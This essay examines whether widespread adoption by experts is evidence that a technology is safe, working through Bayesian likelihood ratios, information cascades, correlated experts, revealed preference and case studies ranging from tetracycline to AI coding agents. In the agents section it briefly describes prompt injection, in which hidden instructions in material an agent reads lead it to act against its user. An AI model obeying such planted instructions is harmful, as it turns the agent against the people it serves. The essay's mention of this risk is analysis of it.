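# What widespread adoption by sophisticated users reveals about a technology's safety

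## What does it mean to treat adoption as evidence of safety?

People often judge whether a technology is safe by looking at who uses it. A patient worries less about a drug on hearing that physicians take it themselves, and a small firm installs a program because large banks run it. They reason that the technology is probably safe because sophisticated users, meaning people with professional knowledge of the technology or its field, use it and would know if it were dangerous. Others rely on these users most when a technology is new and nobody has finished the studies that would directly show whether it is safe.

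People made this inference during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors in February 2021 and found that 90% had taken a vaccine or intended to. The public's average estimate was 57%. The researchers then showed the doctors' answers to a random half of 2,101 adults and followed both halves until November. By July, when any adult could get a vaccine, people who had seen the answers were about 4 percentage points more likely to have had one, and the gap lasted.

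That is a respectable effect for three charts on a screen, but the charts combined doctors' own vaccination plans, their trust in the vaccines, and their willingness to recommend them to patients. The experiment therefore cannot separate the influence of experts' choices from the influence of their opinions. The result also may not hold in other settings. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination* (2024) found, in studies run in December 2021, that people who perceive more agreement among experts support vaccination more, but it found no evidence that the perception causes the support.

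Neither study bears on whether the inference is any good. That depends on what adoption consists of.

### What adoption consists of

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the economics of learning from other people, distinguishes between observing what others do, observing what happens to them as a result, and talking to them. An adoption figure covers only what others do. Anyone using adoption as evidence of safety should distinguish between the decision to adopt, the operating record that builds up with use, and the precautions that users take or drop.

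When a hospital pharmacist decides to order a new drug, she acts partly on what she knows about it independently of anyone else, which economists call her private signal. She also acts on the price, what her employer wants, what other hospitals order, and who will pay if something goes wrong. Her order is therefore evidence about her beliefs, though her incentives make those beliefs harder to infer. This evidence exists before any patient has taken the drug.

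A technology's operating record is how much it has been used and what failures people observed in that use. The record does not depend on the users' judgement, so a million uneventful uses count the same whether or not the users thought about safety. But it covers only harms that would have appeared by now and that somebody would have noticed and written down.

Precautions are easy to overlook because surveys of uptake seldom cover them. A chemist who handles a solvent under a fume hood has adopted the solvent, but her example supports using it under a fume hood, not in a closed kitchen. Precautions also change over time, and outsiders can't easily tell why. Users may drop a safety rule because they have learned that it was unnecessary, or because earlier violations did no visible damage, a drift that sociologists call normalization of deviance.

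These kinds of evidence can support different conclusions. A new technology can be very widely adopted with hardly any operating record, and a technology with a long, clean record may owe it to precautions that later users will skip.

### How far one adoption should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the question exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For adoption and safety:

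new odds of safety = old odds of safety × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(adoption if safe) ÷ P(adoption if dangerous)

Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a tool is safe. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 90% of experts would adopt the tool if it were safe and 20% would if it were dangerous. If one expert, deciding independently, adopts it, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. The odds of safety are then 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 82%.

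Now suppose that 80% of experts would adopt the dangerous tool too, because its harm comes late or falls on other people. Since 90% would still adopt a safe one, the likelihood ratio drops to 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, and the same adoption raises the probability of safety only to about 53%.

| Experts who would adopt a dangerous tool | Likelihood ratio of one adoption | Probability of safety after one adoption, starting at 50% | After one adoption, starting at 10% | After one refusal, starting at 50% |
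|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 33% | 11% |
| 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 11% | 33% |

The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, so a test that comes up positive in 90% of the sick and 80% of the healthy is of little use to a doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general principle that evidence has to discriminate between a hypothesis being true and its being false. People who start with different views of the tool's safety can agree on the likelihood ratio and still reach different conclusions. A sceptic who starts out 10% confident that the tool is safe reaches only 33% after seeing the better adoption evidence.

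If experts adopt nearly everything, an expert's refusal is much more informative than an adoption, as the last column of the table shows. In the weak case, an adoption shifts the observer's estimate by 3 percentage points and a refusal shifts it by 17. An observer who counts only adopters therefore misses the more informative evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the expert decided independently. If she copied earlier adopters, her choice adds less evidence of safety. It adds none in an information cascade, where copying is rational regardless of one's private information.

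Where might a figure like 80% come from? Assume that an expert who sees no danger adopts 90% of the time. Let *d* be the chance that she detects a danger that is really there, and *a* the chance that she adopts anyway once she has detected it. Then:

P(adoption if dangerous) = (1 − *d*) × 0.9 + *d* × *a*

If she never knowingly adopts a dangerous tool, so that *a* is zero, the 20% figure requires her to detect the danger about 78% of the time. The 80% figure can arise if *a* is still zero but she detects the danger only 11% of the time. It can also arise if she still detects it 78% of the time but goes ahead in 77% of those cases because someone else will bear the harm. Having better-informed users helps when the cause is ignorance, but not when it is indifference.

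### Which harms an adopter would notice, and mind

Both *d* and *a* depend on the harm in question, so a technology has no single likelihood ratio for "safe". A professional driver's choice of car is good evidence that the brakes work, but poor evidence about how the exhaust affects a child who lives beside the road.

Risk researchers have listed many ways in which harms differ. Klinke and Renn use eight criteria in *Prometheus unbound*, including how widely the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, and how long it takes to appear. An appendix by the US National Academies adds others, such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether the people exposed know of the danger. For judging evidence from adoption, the most important properties are who bears the harm, how soon it appears, whether anyone can trace it to its cause, and whether it requires an attacker.

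Who bears the harm mainly affects *a*. External harm falls on people other than the user who chose the technology. An expert may fully understand such a harm and still adopt the technology, in which case her choice shows that it is good for her. Some experts do care about bystanders, and liability law or professional rules can make others act as if they did, so *a* need not be high. But an observer cannot tell from the adoption figure whether these influences are present, and has to find out separately.

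Latency, the time between exposure and the appearance of harm, lowers *d*. Asbestos, whose diseases can take decades to appear, is the usual example. Experts can reason from chemistry or animal studies before any harm appears. But their everyday experience of the product doesn't help them detect latent harm, and that experience is much of what outsiders credit them with. The psychologist Paul Slovic built a scale of "knowability" partly on latency, along with whether people can observe the harm and whether science understands it. Course notes on that scale from Sacramento State's *Honors 101* put genetically engineered food at one end and bees, whose harm people can recognize without an expert, at the other.

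A harm can also arrive quickly and still escape notice because it resembles something common. If a drug raises the yearly rate of heart attacks in a group of patients from 10% to 11%, a physician with 200 such patients would see about 22 heart attacks a year instead of 20. Chance alone often changes the count by more than that, so she could prescribe the drug for years in good faith. Tracing the extra cases to the drug would require pooled records from many physicians and a comparison group.

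Some harms occur only when someone attacks the technology. A weak lock works every day until a burglar tries it, and burglars try more often when there is more to steal, which is usually the case as more people install the lock. The first expert users' lack of trouble is therefore weak evidence of safety for later users, who will face more attackers.

Klinke and Renn are right to worry about how severe and irreversible a harm could be. These factors need not change how much an adoption reveals about safety, but they do change how sure one ought to be before going ahead. An 82% chance of safety leaves an 18% chance of danger, which may be tolerable if the harm is as minor as a bad haircut but is intolerable for a bridge.

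### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending email, with limited step-by-step approval. The European Union's description adds that agents pursue goals rather than isolated tasks (quoted in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a 2026 paper on reporting security incidents). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to.

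In programming, where agents have spread fastest, a person types an instruction and the agent reads files, changes code and runs commands until it finishes or needs help. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent Claude Code, found that each instruction led to about ten actions on average and occasionally more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Those who knew the most about the task delegated the most, with about 12 actions per instruction compared with 5 for novices. This may be because the experts trusted the agent more or because they wrote fuller instructions.

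*AI Coding Agents* (JetBrains, 2026) reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in mid-2026 and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells programming tools, including agents. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) relays accounts of engineers who leave agents fixing tests and proposing code changes while they are away from their desks. If people who understand software this well give agents this much of their work, an outsider may reasonably wonder whether the worries about agents are overblown.

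The 90% figure cannot settle that by itself. JetBrains measured how many developers adopted agents, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how many would have adopted them if they were dangerous, which no survey can observe. The answer surely varies by harm. A developer will usually notice quickly when an agent breaks her own program, but she is less likely to notice that it is vulnerable to prompt injection, because nothing happens until someone attacks. In such an attack, instructions hidden in material the agent reads lead it to act against its user. The companion report on agents in the *Singapore Consensus* adds that an agent's long chains of actions may be hard to reconstruct afterwards, which makes it harder to trace a harm to its cause.

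Two users can also look identical in an adoption survey and supply very different evidence. The programmer Simon Willison trusts a recent Claude model with the kinds of problem he has already seen it handle, but still starts every session by telling the agent how to run the tests. His trust is based on a small record of his own use, with that precaution in place. *Experience with AI coding* (2026), a blog post about using an agent at work under access controls that a dedicated team maintains, leaves the employer's security experts to judge whether the AI providers' assurances are true, since "the risk is to the company not to myself".

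Aggregate figures also offer weak evidence of precautions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of the people who use AI coding assistants or agents use them every day, and 67% of those developing with AI have it write code in areas they already know. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which are the live systems customers depend on. Some of the rest are presumably being careful, but others may have employers who forbid it or jobs that don't involve production systems.

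## How much do many adopters add to the evidence of a few?

An outsider who hears that thousands of experts use a tool can multiply the likelihood ratios of their adoptions only if the experts decided independently, and experts watch each other. If each independent adoption carries a likelihood ratio of 4.5, as in the earlier example, two turn even odds into about 20 to 1, three turn them into about 91 to 1, and a few dozen would settle almost any question of safety.

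*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how little a large crowd can add to the evidence of a few. Everyone in its model is rational and wants only to make the right choice. Nobody faces pressure to conform, has a competitor to keep up with, or gains by using what others use. Any herding, meaning many people converging on the same choice, therefore comes from information alone.

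### How a cascade starts

In the simplest version of the model, applied to safety, a tool is initially equally likely to be safe or dangerous. People decide one after another whether to adopt it, and adopting is the right choice only if the tool is safe. Each person has one private signal, favourable or unfavourable, which is correct with probability *p*. This probability is above one half and the same for everyone, and people's errors are independent. People can see what everyone before them chose, but not the earlier signals or how the choices turned out. Anyone who finds the two options equally good tosses a coin.

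Suppose *p* is 0.7. The first person has only her own signal, so she adopts if it is favourable and rejects if it is not. Anyone watching can therefore infer her signal. If she adopts, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33, which raises the probability that the tool is safe from 50% to 70%.

The second person also adopts if his signal is favourable. If it is unfavourable, it exactly cancels the favourable signal he has inferred from her choice, so he tosses a coin. He therefore adopts 85% of the time if the tool is safe (the 70% of cases with a favourable signal, plus half of the other 30%) and 65% of the time if it is dangerous. His adoption has a likelihood ratio of only 0.85 ÷ 0.65 = 1.31, because observers can't tell whether he had a favourable signal or tossed a coin.

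After two adoptions, the odds of safety are 2.33 × 1.31 = 3.05. An unfavourable signal would reduce the third person's odds to 3.05 / 2.33 = 1.31, which still favours adopting. She therefore adopts whichever signal she has, and an information cascade begins. The fourth person learns nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him.

If one of the first two people adopts and the other rejects, their signals must have been opposite, so the evidence cancels and the third person is in the same position as the first. Only the lead therefore matters, not the total. When adoptions and rejections are level, people follow their own signals. When adoptions lead by one, a person with an unfavourable signal tosses a coin. When they lead by two, everyone after that adopts, whatever their own signal. A lead of two rejections starts a cascade of rejection in the same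 way. One of these cascades usually starts early. At *p* = 0.7, the chance that ten people decide without starting one is about 0.04%.

The chance that the crowd ends up right follows from looking at people in pairs. If the tool is safe, the first two both adopt with probability *p*(*p* + 1)/2, which is 0.595 here. They split with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.21, and the next pair starts again from nothing. Dividing the chance that a pair starts the correct cascade by the chance that it starts any cascade gives:

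P(correct cascade) = *p*(*p* + 1) ÷ [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

At *p* = 0.7 this is 0.595 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.753. So about a quarter of the time, an unlimited number of reasonably well-informed people will all make the same mistake, even though pooling their signals would have shown them the truth.

### What a million adopters are worth

An observer who sees a million people adopt and none refuse should therefore multiply the odds of safety by 0.753 ÷ 0.247, or about 3.05. If only one person had adopted, the factor would have been 2.33. If ten people had each followed their own signal and adopted, it would have been 2.33¹⁰, or about 4,800, which raises even odds to a 99.98% probability of safety.

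| Accuracy of each private signal | Likelihood ratio of one adopter | A million adopters in a cascade | Ten adopters who each followed their own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 58 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 3.05 | about 4,800 |
| 80% | 4 | 6 | about 1 million |
| 90% | 9 | 15.5 | about 3.5 billion |

More accurate signals make the crowd's choice better evidence, but the crowd's likelihood ratio is always less than twice that of its first member. (The exact factor is (1 + *p*)/(2 − *p*).) If the users are sophisticated, the first one's choice already provides nearly all the benefit of their sophistication.

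In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Eyster and Rabin in which everyone assumes that each earlier choice rested only on the chooser's private information. Later people therefore count the first few signals repeatedly and can become highly confident of the wrong answer. An outsider who multiplies likelihood ratios across a profession makes the same error.

Counting separate groups of adopters is more useful than counting individual adopters. If engineers in five countries adopted a tool without seeing what the other countries were doing, each country's cascade would be a separate piece of evidence. At *p* = 0.7, the five together would have a likelihood ratio of about 264, however many engineers each country had. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggested in 1992 that societies might benefit from keeping groups apart at first for this reason, and letting them share information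 later. Few professions are so isolated now, but a field with its own laboratories and its own reasons for doubt may come close.

Refusals also need to be visible. We can easily find out how many people bought a car, but not how many considered it and decided against it. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues covers a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see the number of earlier adopters but no refusals, and have no idea how many people decided before them. A cascade of rejection cannot start, because someone who sees no adopters might be first. In a large population, a cascade of adoption is then certain whether the product is good or bad, so its occurrence has a likelihood ratio of 1. If people have some idea of how many decided before them, a low number of adopters becomes a warning, and cascades of rejection are possible again.

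Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached a similar result with a different model. People choose from a continuous range of options, exactly one of which is right. Some have no signal, and the rest have one that either identifies the right option or is pure noise. Someone who is indifferent between following her own signal and copying another person follows her own. Banerjee chose this rule to make herding harder, but herding still happens. Once the first two people have made the same informed choice, the third does best to copy them unless her own signal matches an option already chosen. However large the population, there is some chance that nobody ever finds the right option.

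Banerjee's introduction has a simpler example, which he credits to a referee. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, and all start out thinking there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better. Ninety-nine have private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first's, so the slight initial lean towards A decides his choice. Everyone else goes to A too, and even the second customer's choice adds nothing to the evidence from the first.

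### Fashion leaders

Experts differ in how much they know, and this can make a crowd less informative. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the term "fashion leader" for someone with better information whose choice others copy. Suppose the first person's signal is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70%. If the second person's signal disagrees with her choice, he copies her instead of tossing a coin, because her signal is slightly better. Everyone after him does the same. The whole crowd then has a likelihood ratio of 0.71 ÷ 0.29, or about 2.4, compared with 3.05 if everyone were equally informed.

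If the first person's signal is instead 69% accurate, the second person always follows his own signal, so the others learn something from his choice. Two adoptions then have a likelihood ratio of about 5.2. Everyone from the third person on is better off when the first person is slightly less well informed than they are.

In practice, the first adopters may know far more than their followers. If a toxicologist who is right 95% of the time adopts first and others copy her, their adoption is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 19, but all of that evidence comes from her judgment. An outsider would learn more by finding out what she knew than by counting how many people followed her.

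The model fixes the order of choices, but one reason to expect the best-informed to go first in real life too is that they have the least to learn by waiting. In a model by Zhang, which Bikhchandani and colleagues summarize, people can delay, and each knows only how good their own information is. Everybody waits until the person with the best information acts, and then everybody else acts at once. When a technology spreads through a profession in a few months, hundreds of experts may seem to have examined and approved it when only one of them did.

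Some institutions try to keep people from simply following others' judgments, but nobody arranges the adoption of software or solvents this way. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and some courts today, including the US Navy's, have similar rules. In a 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that patients who want a second opinion might choose not to tell the second doctor what the first one said.

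### Fragility

Since a cascade rests on little information, a little more can break it. Suppose the crowd has settled on adopting, with *p* = 0.7, and somebody publishes an unfavourable test that is only 65% accurate, less than any one person's private signal. The odds of safety fall from 3.05 to about 1.64. The next person with an unfavourable signal calculates odds of 0.7 and refuses, so private signals affect decisions again. This holds whether ten people or ten million have already adopted. Bikhchandani and colleagues applied the same reasoning to smoking, concluding that its adoption by a large part of society is no reason not to investigate its effects.

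Unlike other kinds of conformity, a cascade does not become harder to reverse as it grows. When people use a product because it works with everyone else's, or because they would be punished for refusing, each new adopter makes it harder to leave. If a practice survives a run of bad news, then either something besides imitation is sustaining it or people have better reasons for it than a cascade would give them.

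Steady public evidence makes the crowd more likely to be right. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when each person's signal is 75% accurate, there is an 81% chance that the crowd is in the correct cascade by the thousandth person. The chance rises to 86% if an average of one signal per thousand people becomes public, and to 98% if ten do. Adoption that has lasted through years of independent testing therefore deserves much more weight than adoption that preceded the tests, provided the tests looked for the harm in question.

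Tonsillectomy is the most telling example of a possible cascade among experts. For decades surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, without controlled studies to support the practice. Most of the operations were unnecessary, and some children died. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others three times as much, and the only explanation anyone could find was a difference in medical opinion. In the late 1960s and the 1970s the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. Such large local differences would be expected if doctors copied the doctors around them, but also if doctors in each region had learned from the same few teachers, so the figures cannot establish a cascade in the strict sense. Either way, the number of surgeons performing the operation made the evidence for it look much stronger than it was.

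### When a crowd is better evidence

The binary model makes extreme assumptions, and relaxing them can make a crowd much more informative. One assumption is that people can only adopt or reject a technology, but in practice they can also adopt it to varying degrees. A physician may prescribe a new drug to one patient or to fifty, and others can infer from the number how confident she is. With a continuous range of choices, cascades need not form.

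A few extra options may not be enough, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which signals are 70% accurate and the penalty grows with the square of the error. If people can adopt fully, halfway or not at all, the first person goes halfway whatever her signal is, because the penalty for a full commitment would be too large if it were wrong. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her signal, and everyone copies her. With five evenly spaced options, people's choices respond to their signals, and the typical error drops from 0.5 to less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When signals are only 51% accurate, increasing the number of options from three to 49 brings no improvement.

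Private signals can also be strong enough to override a crowd. In the example with *p* = 0.7, the crowd is right about 75% of the time, so anyone whose evidence is more accurate than that will act on it. If an engineer with a 90% accurate test arrives late and adopts, she multiplies the odds by 9, because she would have refused if the test had gone badly. Smith and Sørensen proved in 2000, as Bikhchandani and colleagues recount, that if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be, somebody with overwhelming evidence eventually breaks any mistaken consensus and the crowd settles on the right choice. If signal strength is limited, the crowd can stay wrong forever.

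"Eventually" may be a long time, and the theorem assumes that signals are free. In the binary model, if signals cost even a tiny amount, the second person never buys one. An unfavourable signal would at most leave him indifferent between the two options, so he cannot do better than copying the first person. Everyone else copies her too, and a million adopters provide exactly as much evidence as one. This is a serious limitation in practice, because testing a technology properly takes time and attention, and an expert who trusts her colleagues has a strong reason to skip it.

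Strong signals also make a lone refusal worth investigating. The survey describes a model by Callander and Hörner in which most diners are tourists who know little about a restaurant and a few are locals who know whether it is good. A tourist who sees two people go in and one walk away does better to follow the one who walked away, because tourists tend to copy and the person who broke with the others is probably a local.

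Finally, people can often see how earlier choices turned out. Visible failures, like the public test results described above, can break a mistaken cascade. But a crowd may settle for a tolerable product and never learn that an alternative is better, because nobody tries the alternative. Outcomes also help only if the harm is already visible. If a disease takes twenty years to appear, ten years of good reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 for whether the product causes it.

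### Experts who share their sources

Experts can also be wrong together without copying one another, because they read the same studies or trained in the same departments. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of such experts is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". In the simplest case, *n* experts estimate some quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Then:

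effective number of experts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, where variance measures how much estimates scatter. If the experts' errors are independent, averaging *n* estimates divides the variance of a single estimate by *n*. If the errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because shared errors do not average out. The effective number is the number of independent experts whose average would have the same variance.

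As *n* grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.5, a thousand experts count as about two independent ones, and so do a million. At *r* = 0.1, a thousand count as about ten. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) similarly finds that when experts state probabilities, many perfectly correlated experts are no more accurate than one, while many independent experts come close to perfect information.

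How large is *r* in practice? *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects measurements from earlier studies. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The figure was 0.76 to 0.79 for physicians and 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models. The paper also presents a model of why experts agree, in which correlation among the pieces of information they use plays a central part.

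With *r* = 0.60 in the formula, the 13 people at *Time* would be equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. That figure is probably too low, because Broomell and Budescu report correlations between the experts' opinions, while the formula requires correlations between their errors. Two good forecasters often agree because both are close to the truth, and such agreement is not redundant. The error correlation is therefore likely to be lower, though nobody can measure it for a safety question until the true answer is known.

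*Bridging Dependence* (2026) converts copying into correlation, using a model in which each person copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise follows their own signal. If leader and followers are equally accurate, two followers share an error through the leader only when both copy, so the correlation *r* is the square of the probability of copying. A profession whose members copy one leader 71% of the time therefore has an *r* of about 0.5. Although its members make up their own minds in nearly a third of cases, together they provide only about as much evidence as two independent experts.

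The effective number is exact for averages but only a rough guide to yes-or-no choices such as adoption. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated such choices with panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If the advisers are independent, all 14 are wrong together about 5 times in 100 million. If the hidden scores that determine their answers have a correlation of 0.2, this rises to about 5 times in 10,000, and at 0.5 to about 1.5 times in 100. At 0.5, all 14 are right together about 20% of the time under the same model, so unanimous approval has a likelihood ratio of about 13, compared with 2.33 for a single adviser. Someone who wrongly assumed the 14 were independent would calculate a ratio of about 140,000.

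### Harms the adopters know nothing about

These calculations treat safety as a single question, but the likelihood ratio depends on the harm, as with the driver's brakes and exhaust. Suppose that chemists deciding whether to use a new solvent have private signals that are 70% accurate about whether it causes acute poisoning but carry no information about whether it causes cancer twenty years later, and that the two harms are unrelated. A chemist is then just as likely to adopt the solvent if it causes cancer as if it does not, so her adoption has a likelihood ratio of 1 for cancer. Multiplying the ratios for ten independent chemists still gives 1. Their adoption raises the probability that the solvent does not cause acute poisoning from 50% to 99.98%, but does not change the probability that it causes cancer.

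Even slight knowledge would make a difference if the chemists used it independently. If each had a signal about cancer that was right 51% of the time, and adopted or refused on that basis, a hundred adoptions would have a likelihood ratio of about 55, compared with 1.05 in a cascade. This effect of combining independent judgements is the best argument for taking the judgement of a large profession seriously on questions where no single member knows much.

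The chemists would also have to act on such a faint signal for it to affect the number of adopters. A chemist who has good evidence that the solvent works, and only a vague suspicion that it causes cancer, will usually adopt it anyway. She might mention her suspicion if asked, but her adoption will not reveal it.

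## What does a decision to adopt reveal besides a belief about safety?

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, an approach they call revealed preference. If a chemist picks one of three equally priced solvents, she presumably expects it to serve her best. But her choice reflects everything she expects to gain and lose personally, compared with her alternatives, and her belief about safety is only one part of that.

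A little algebra shows how much an adoption reveals about the belief. Let *q* be the probability, in her opinion, that the technology is dangerous, *h* the total harm it would do if it were, and *s* the share of that harm that would fall on her. Let *b* be her benefit from using it and *v* the value to her of her best alternative. If she simply weighs average gains against average losses, she adopts when:

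*b* − *q* × *s* × *h* > *v*

Rearranging gives:

*q* < (*b* − *v*) ÷ (*s* × *h*)

Her adoption therefore sets an upper limit on how likely she thinks the danger is. Suppose a tool would save an engineer $5,000 worth of work and would do $50,000 of damage if it were dangerous. If all the damage would fall on her and she can refuse the tool at no cost, her adoption shows she thinks danger is less than 10% likely. Each of the other rows below changes one assumption.

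| Her situation | Adoption shows she puts the probability of danger below |
|---|---|
| She would bear all the damage and can refuse freely | 10% |
| She would bear a fifth of the damage | 50% |
| She would bear a tenth of the damage | 100% |
| Refusing would cost her $10,000 in pay | 30% |
| Using the tool would cost her $2,000 in reputation | 6% |

An engineer might adopt the tool even if she were nearly certain that it was dangerous, because she would bear only a tenth of the damage, or because she would bear all of it but gain $50,000 from the tool. The people who benefit most from a technology are often its keenest users, and their use is the weakest evidence of its safety.

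### Rivals and other users

External harm lowers *s*. Competition lowers *v*, because a firm that refuses a useful technology loses customers to firms that adopt it. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026), an article in a newsletter for software engineers, gives an example from Anthropic, which generates about 80% of its production code with its own agent. For a while, the company's main website deleted the first words that paying customers typed, and nobody there noticed until Orosz complained publicly. Orosz still thinks that putting speed before polish made business sense. Anthropic built a product for working with office documents in ten days, and Microsoft took two to three months to launch a competing product in response. Anthropic's heavy use of agents is good evidence that they are fast but poor evidence about bugs, because customers put up with many bugs.

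Other people's adoption can also make refusing worse when nobody is competing for customers. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured this for TikTok and Instagram in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Students had no reason to misstate their price, because the experimenters would later draw a real payment at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. The average TikTok user wanted $55 and the average Instagram user $47. On the usual reading of revealed preference, both products make their users better off.

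The researchers then asked the students to value a deactivation that would cover every participating student at their university, including themselves, and would go ahead if two-thirds of the students there signed up. The average TikTok user was now willing to pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6. About 60% of active TikTok users and 46% of active Instagram users would have paid something to lose a product they were using, as long as the other participants lost it too.

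The difference between the two valuations, about $79 over four weeks for TikTok, is roughly what a user loses by being the only one left out. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off using it and $79 worse off abstaining while others use it, so she uses it. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), fear of missing out is the most common main reason users give for staying on a platform they wish did not exist, cited by 40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram.

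The size of the trap is uncertain, especially for TikTok. When the researchers simply asked, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of Instagram users. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually tired of social media. But a general dislike of technology does not explain the result, because students who answered the same questions about map apps were glad those apps existed.

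The students put a value on the platforms as a whole, so the experiment does not measure beliefs about safety. It does show that people may keep using a product they think makes their lives worse. Bursztyn and colleagues also argue that a platform's earliest users usually do benefit from its existence, because they joined when staying off it had few drawbacks, and that the share of trapped users rises as the platform grows. If so, later adopters reveal less than early ones even without a cascade, in which people copy each other's judgement.

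Traps may exist outside social media. In a survey that Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) included in an earlier draft, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without those brands. Similarly, an engineer might use an AI agent because her colleagues' use of agents has raised everyone's expectations of how much work is normal in a week, even though she wishes nobody had one.

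### Marketing

Many experts may also adopt a product because the same company persuaded them all. The best-known study of how a new technology spreads among experts seems to have missed this. In the mid-1950s the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how doctors in four Illinois cities took up the antibiotic tetracycline, which the drug company Lederle had launched in November 1953. Interviewers asked 228 doctors whom they turned to for advice and discussed their work with. The researchers also searched prescription records to find when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. They concluded, in a 1957 article and a later book, that doctors had influenced one another to prescribe it, and their study became a standard example of social contagion.

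Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, reanalysed the data and included the drug's advertising, which the original study had left out. They counted the pages of advertising in three widely read medical publications and estimated how the odds that a doctor would start prescribing in a given month depended on the doctor's contacts. Without the advertising figures, a doctor whose contacts had all adopted had two to three times the odds of one whose contacts had not. When the figures were included, Lederle's advertising had a clear effect, but the effect of contacts was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all four versions of the analysis, and the estimate was slightly negative in two.

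Lederle had budgeted to send every physician in the United States 105 mailings in the drug's first year, and its salesmen called on all the doctors in the study. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one salesman recalled, using the brand name. When the original researchers asked adopters what had first influenced them, 57% credited a salesman and 7% a colleague. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote Max Weber's remark that people who open their umbrellas at the same time when a shower starts are reacting to the rain, not to each other.

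The effects of advertising and of the number of adopters are hard to separate in the reanalysis, because the two rose together and the advertising measure was the same for every doctor in a given month. Van den Bulte and Lilien accept that they could have missed subtle influence between colleagues. But among doctors deciding in the same month, those with more adopters among their contacts were no more likely to adopt, whereas contagion should have made them more likely to.

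Adoption that results from a sales campaign is evidence of safety to the extent that the company would have marketed a dangerous product less. Lederle had strong commercial reasons to promote tetracycline, and would have had the same reasons if the drug had caused a slow harm that nobody yet knew about. Adoption driven by the campaign would be about as likely with such a harm as without it, a likelihood ratio close to 1, however many doctors the campaign reached.

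For side effects that doctors already knew about, their choices were much better evidence. Tetracycline caused fewer of them than the three similar antibiotics on the market and cost patients the same. Doctors had also recently largely abandoned one of those rivals, chloramphenicol, after the American Medical Association warned of its side effects in the summer of 1952 and regulators briefly took it off the market. Its share of sales in this group of antibiotics fell from 38% to 5% in four months and had recovered only to 10% a year later. The side effects fell on patients, but conscience, reputation and frightened patients evidently gave doctors a stake in the harm once it was public, so their *s* was not zero.

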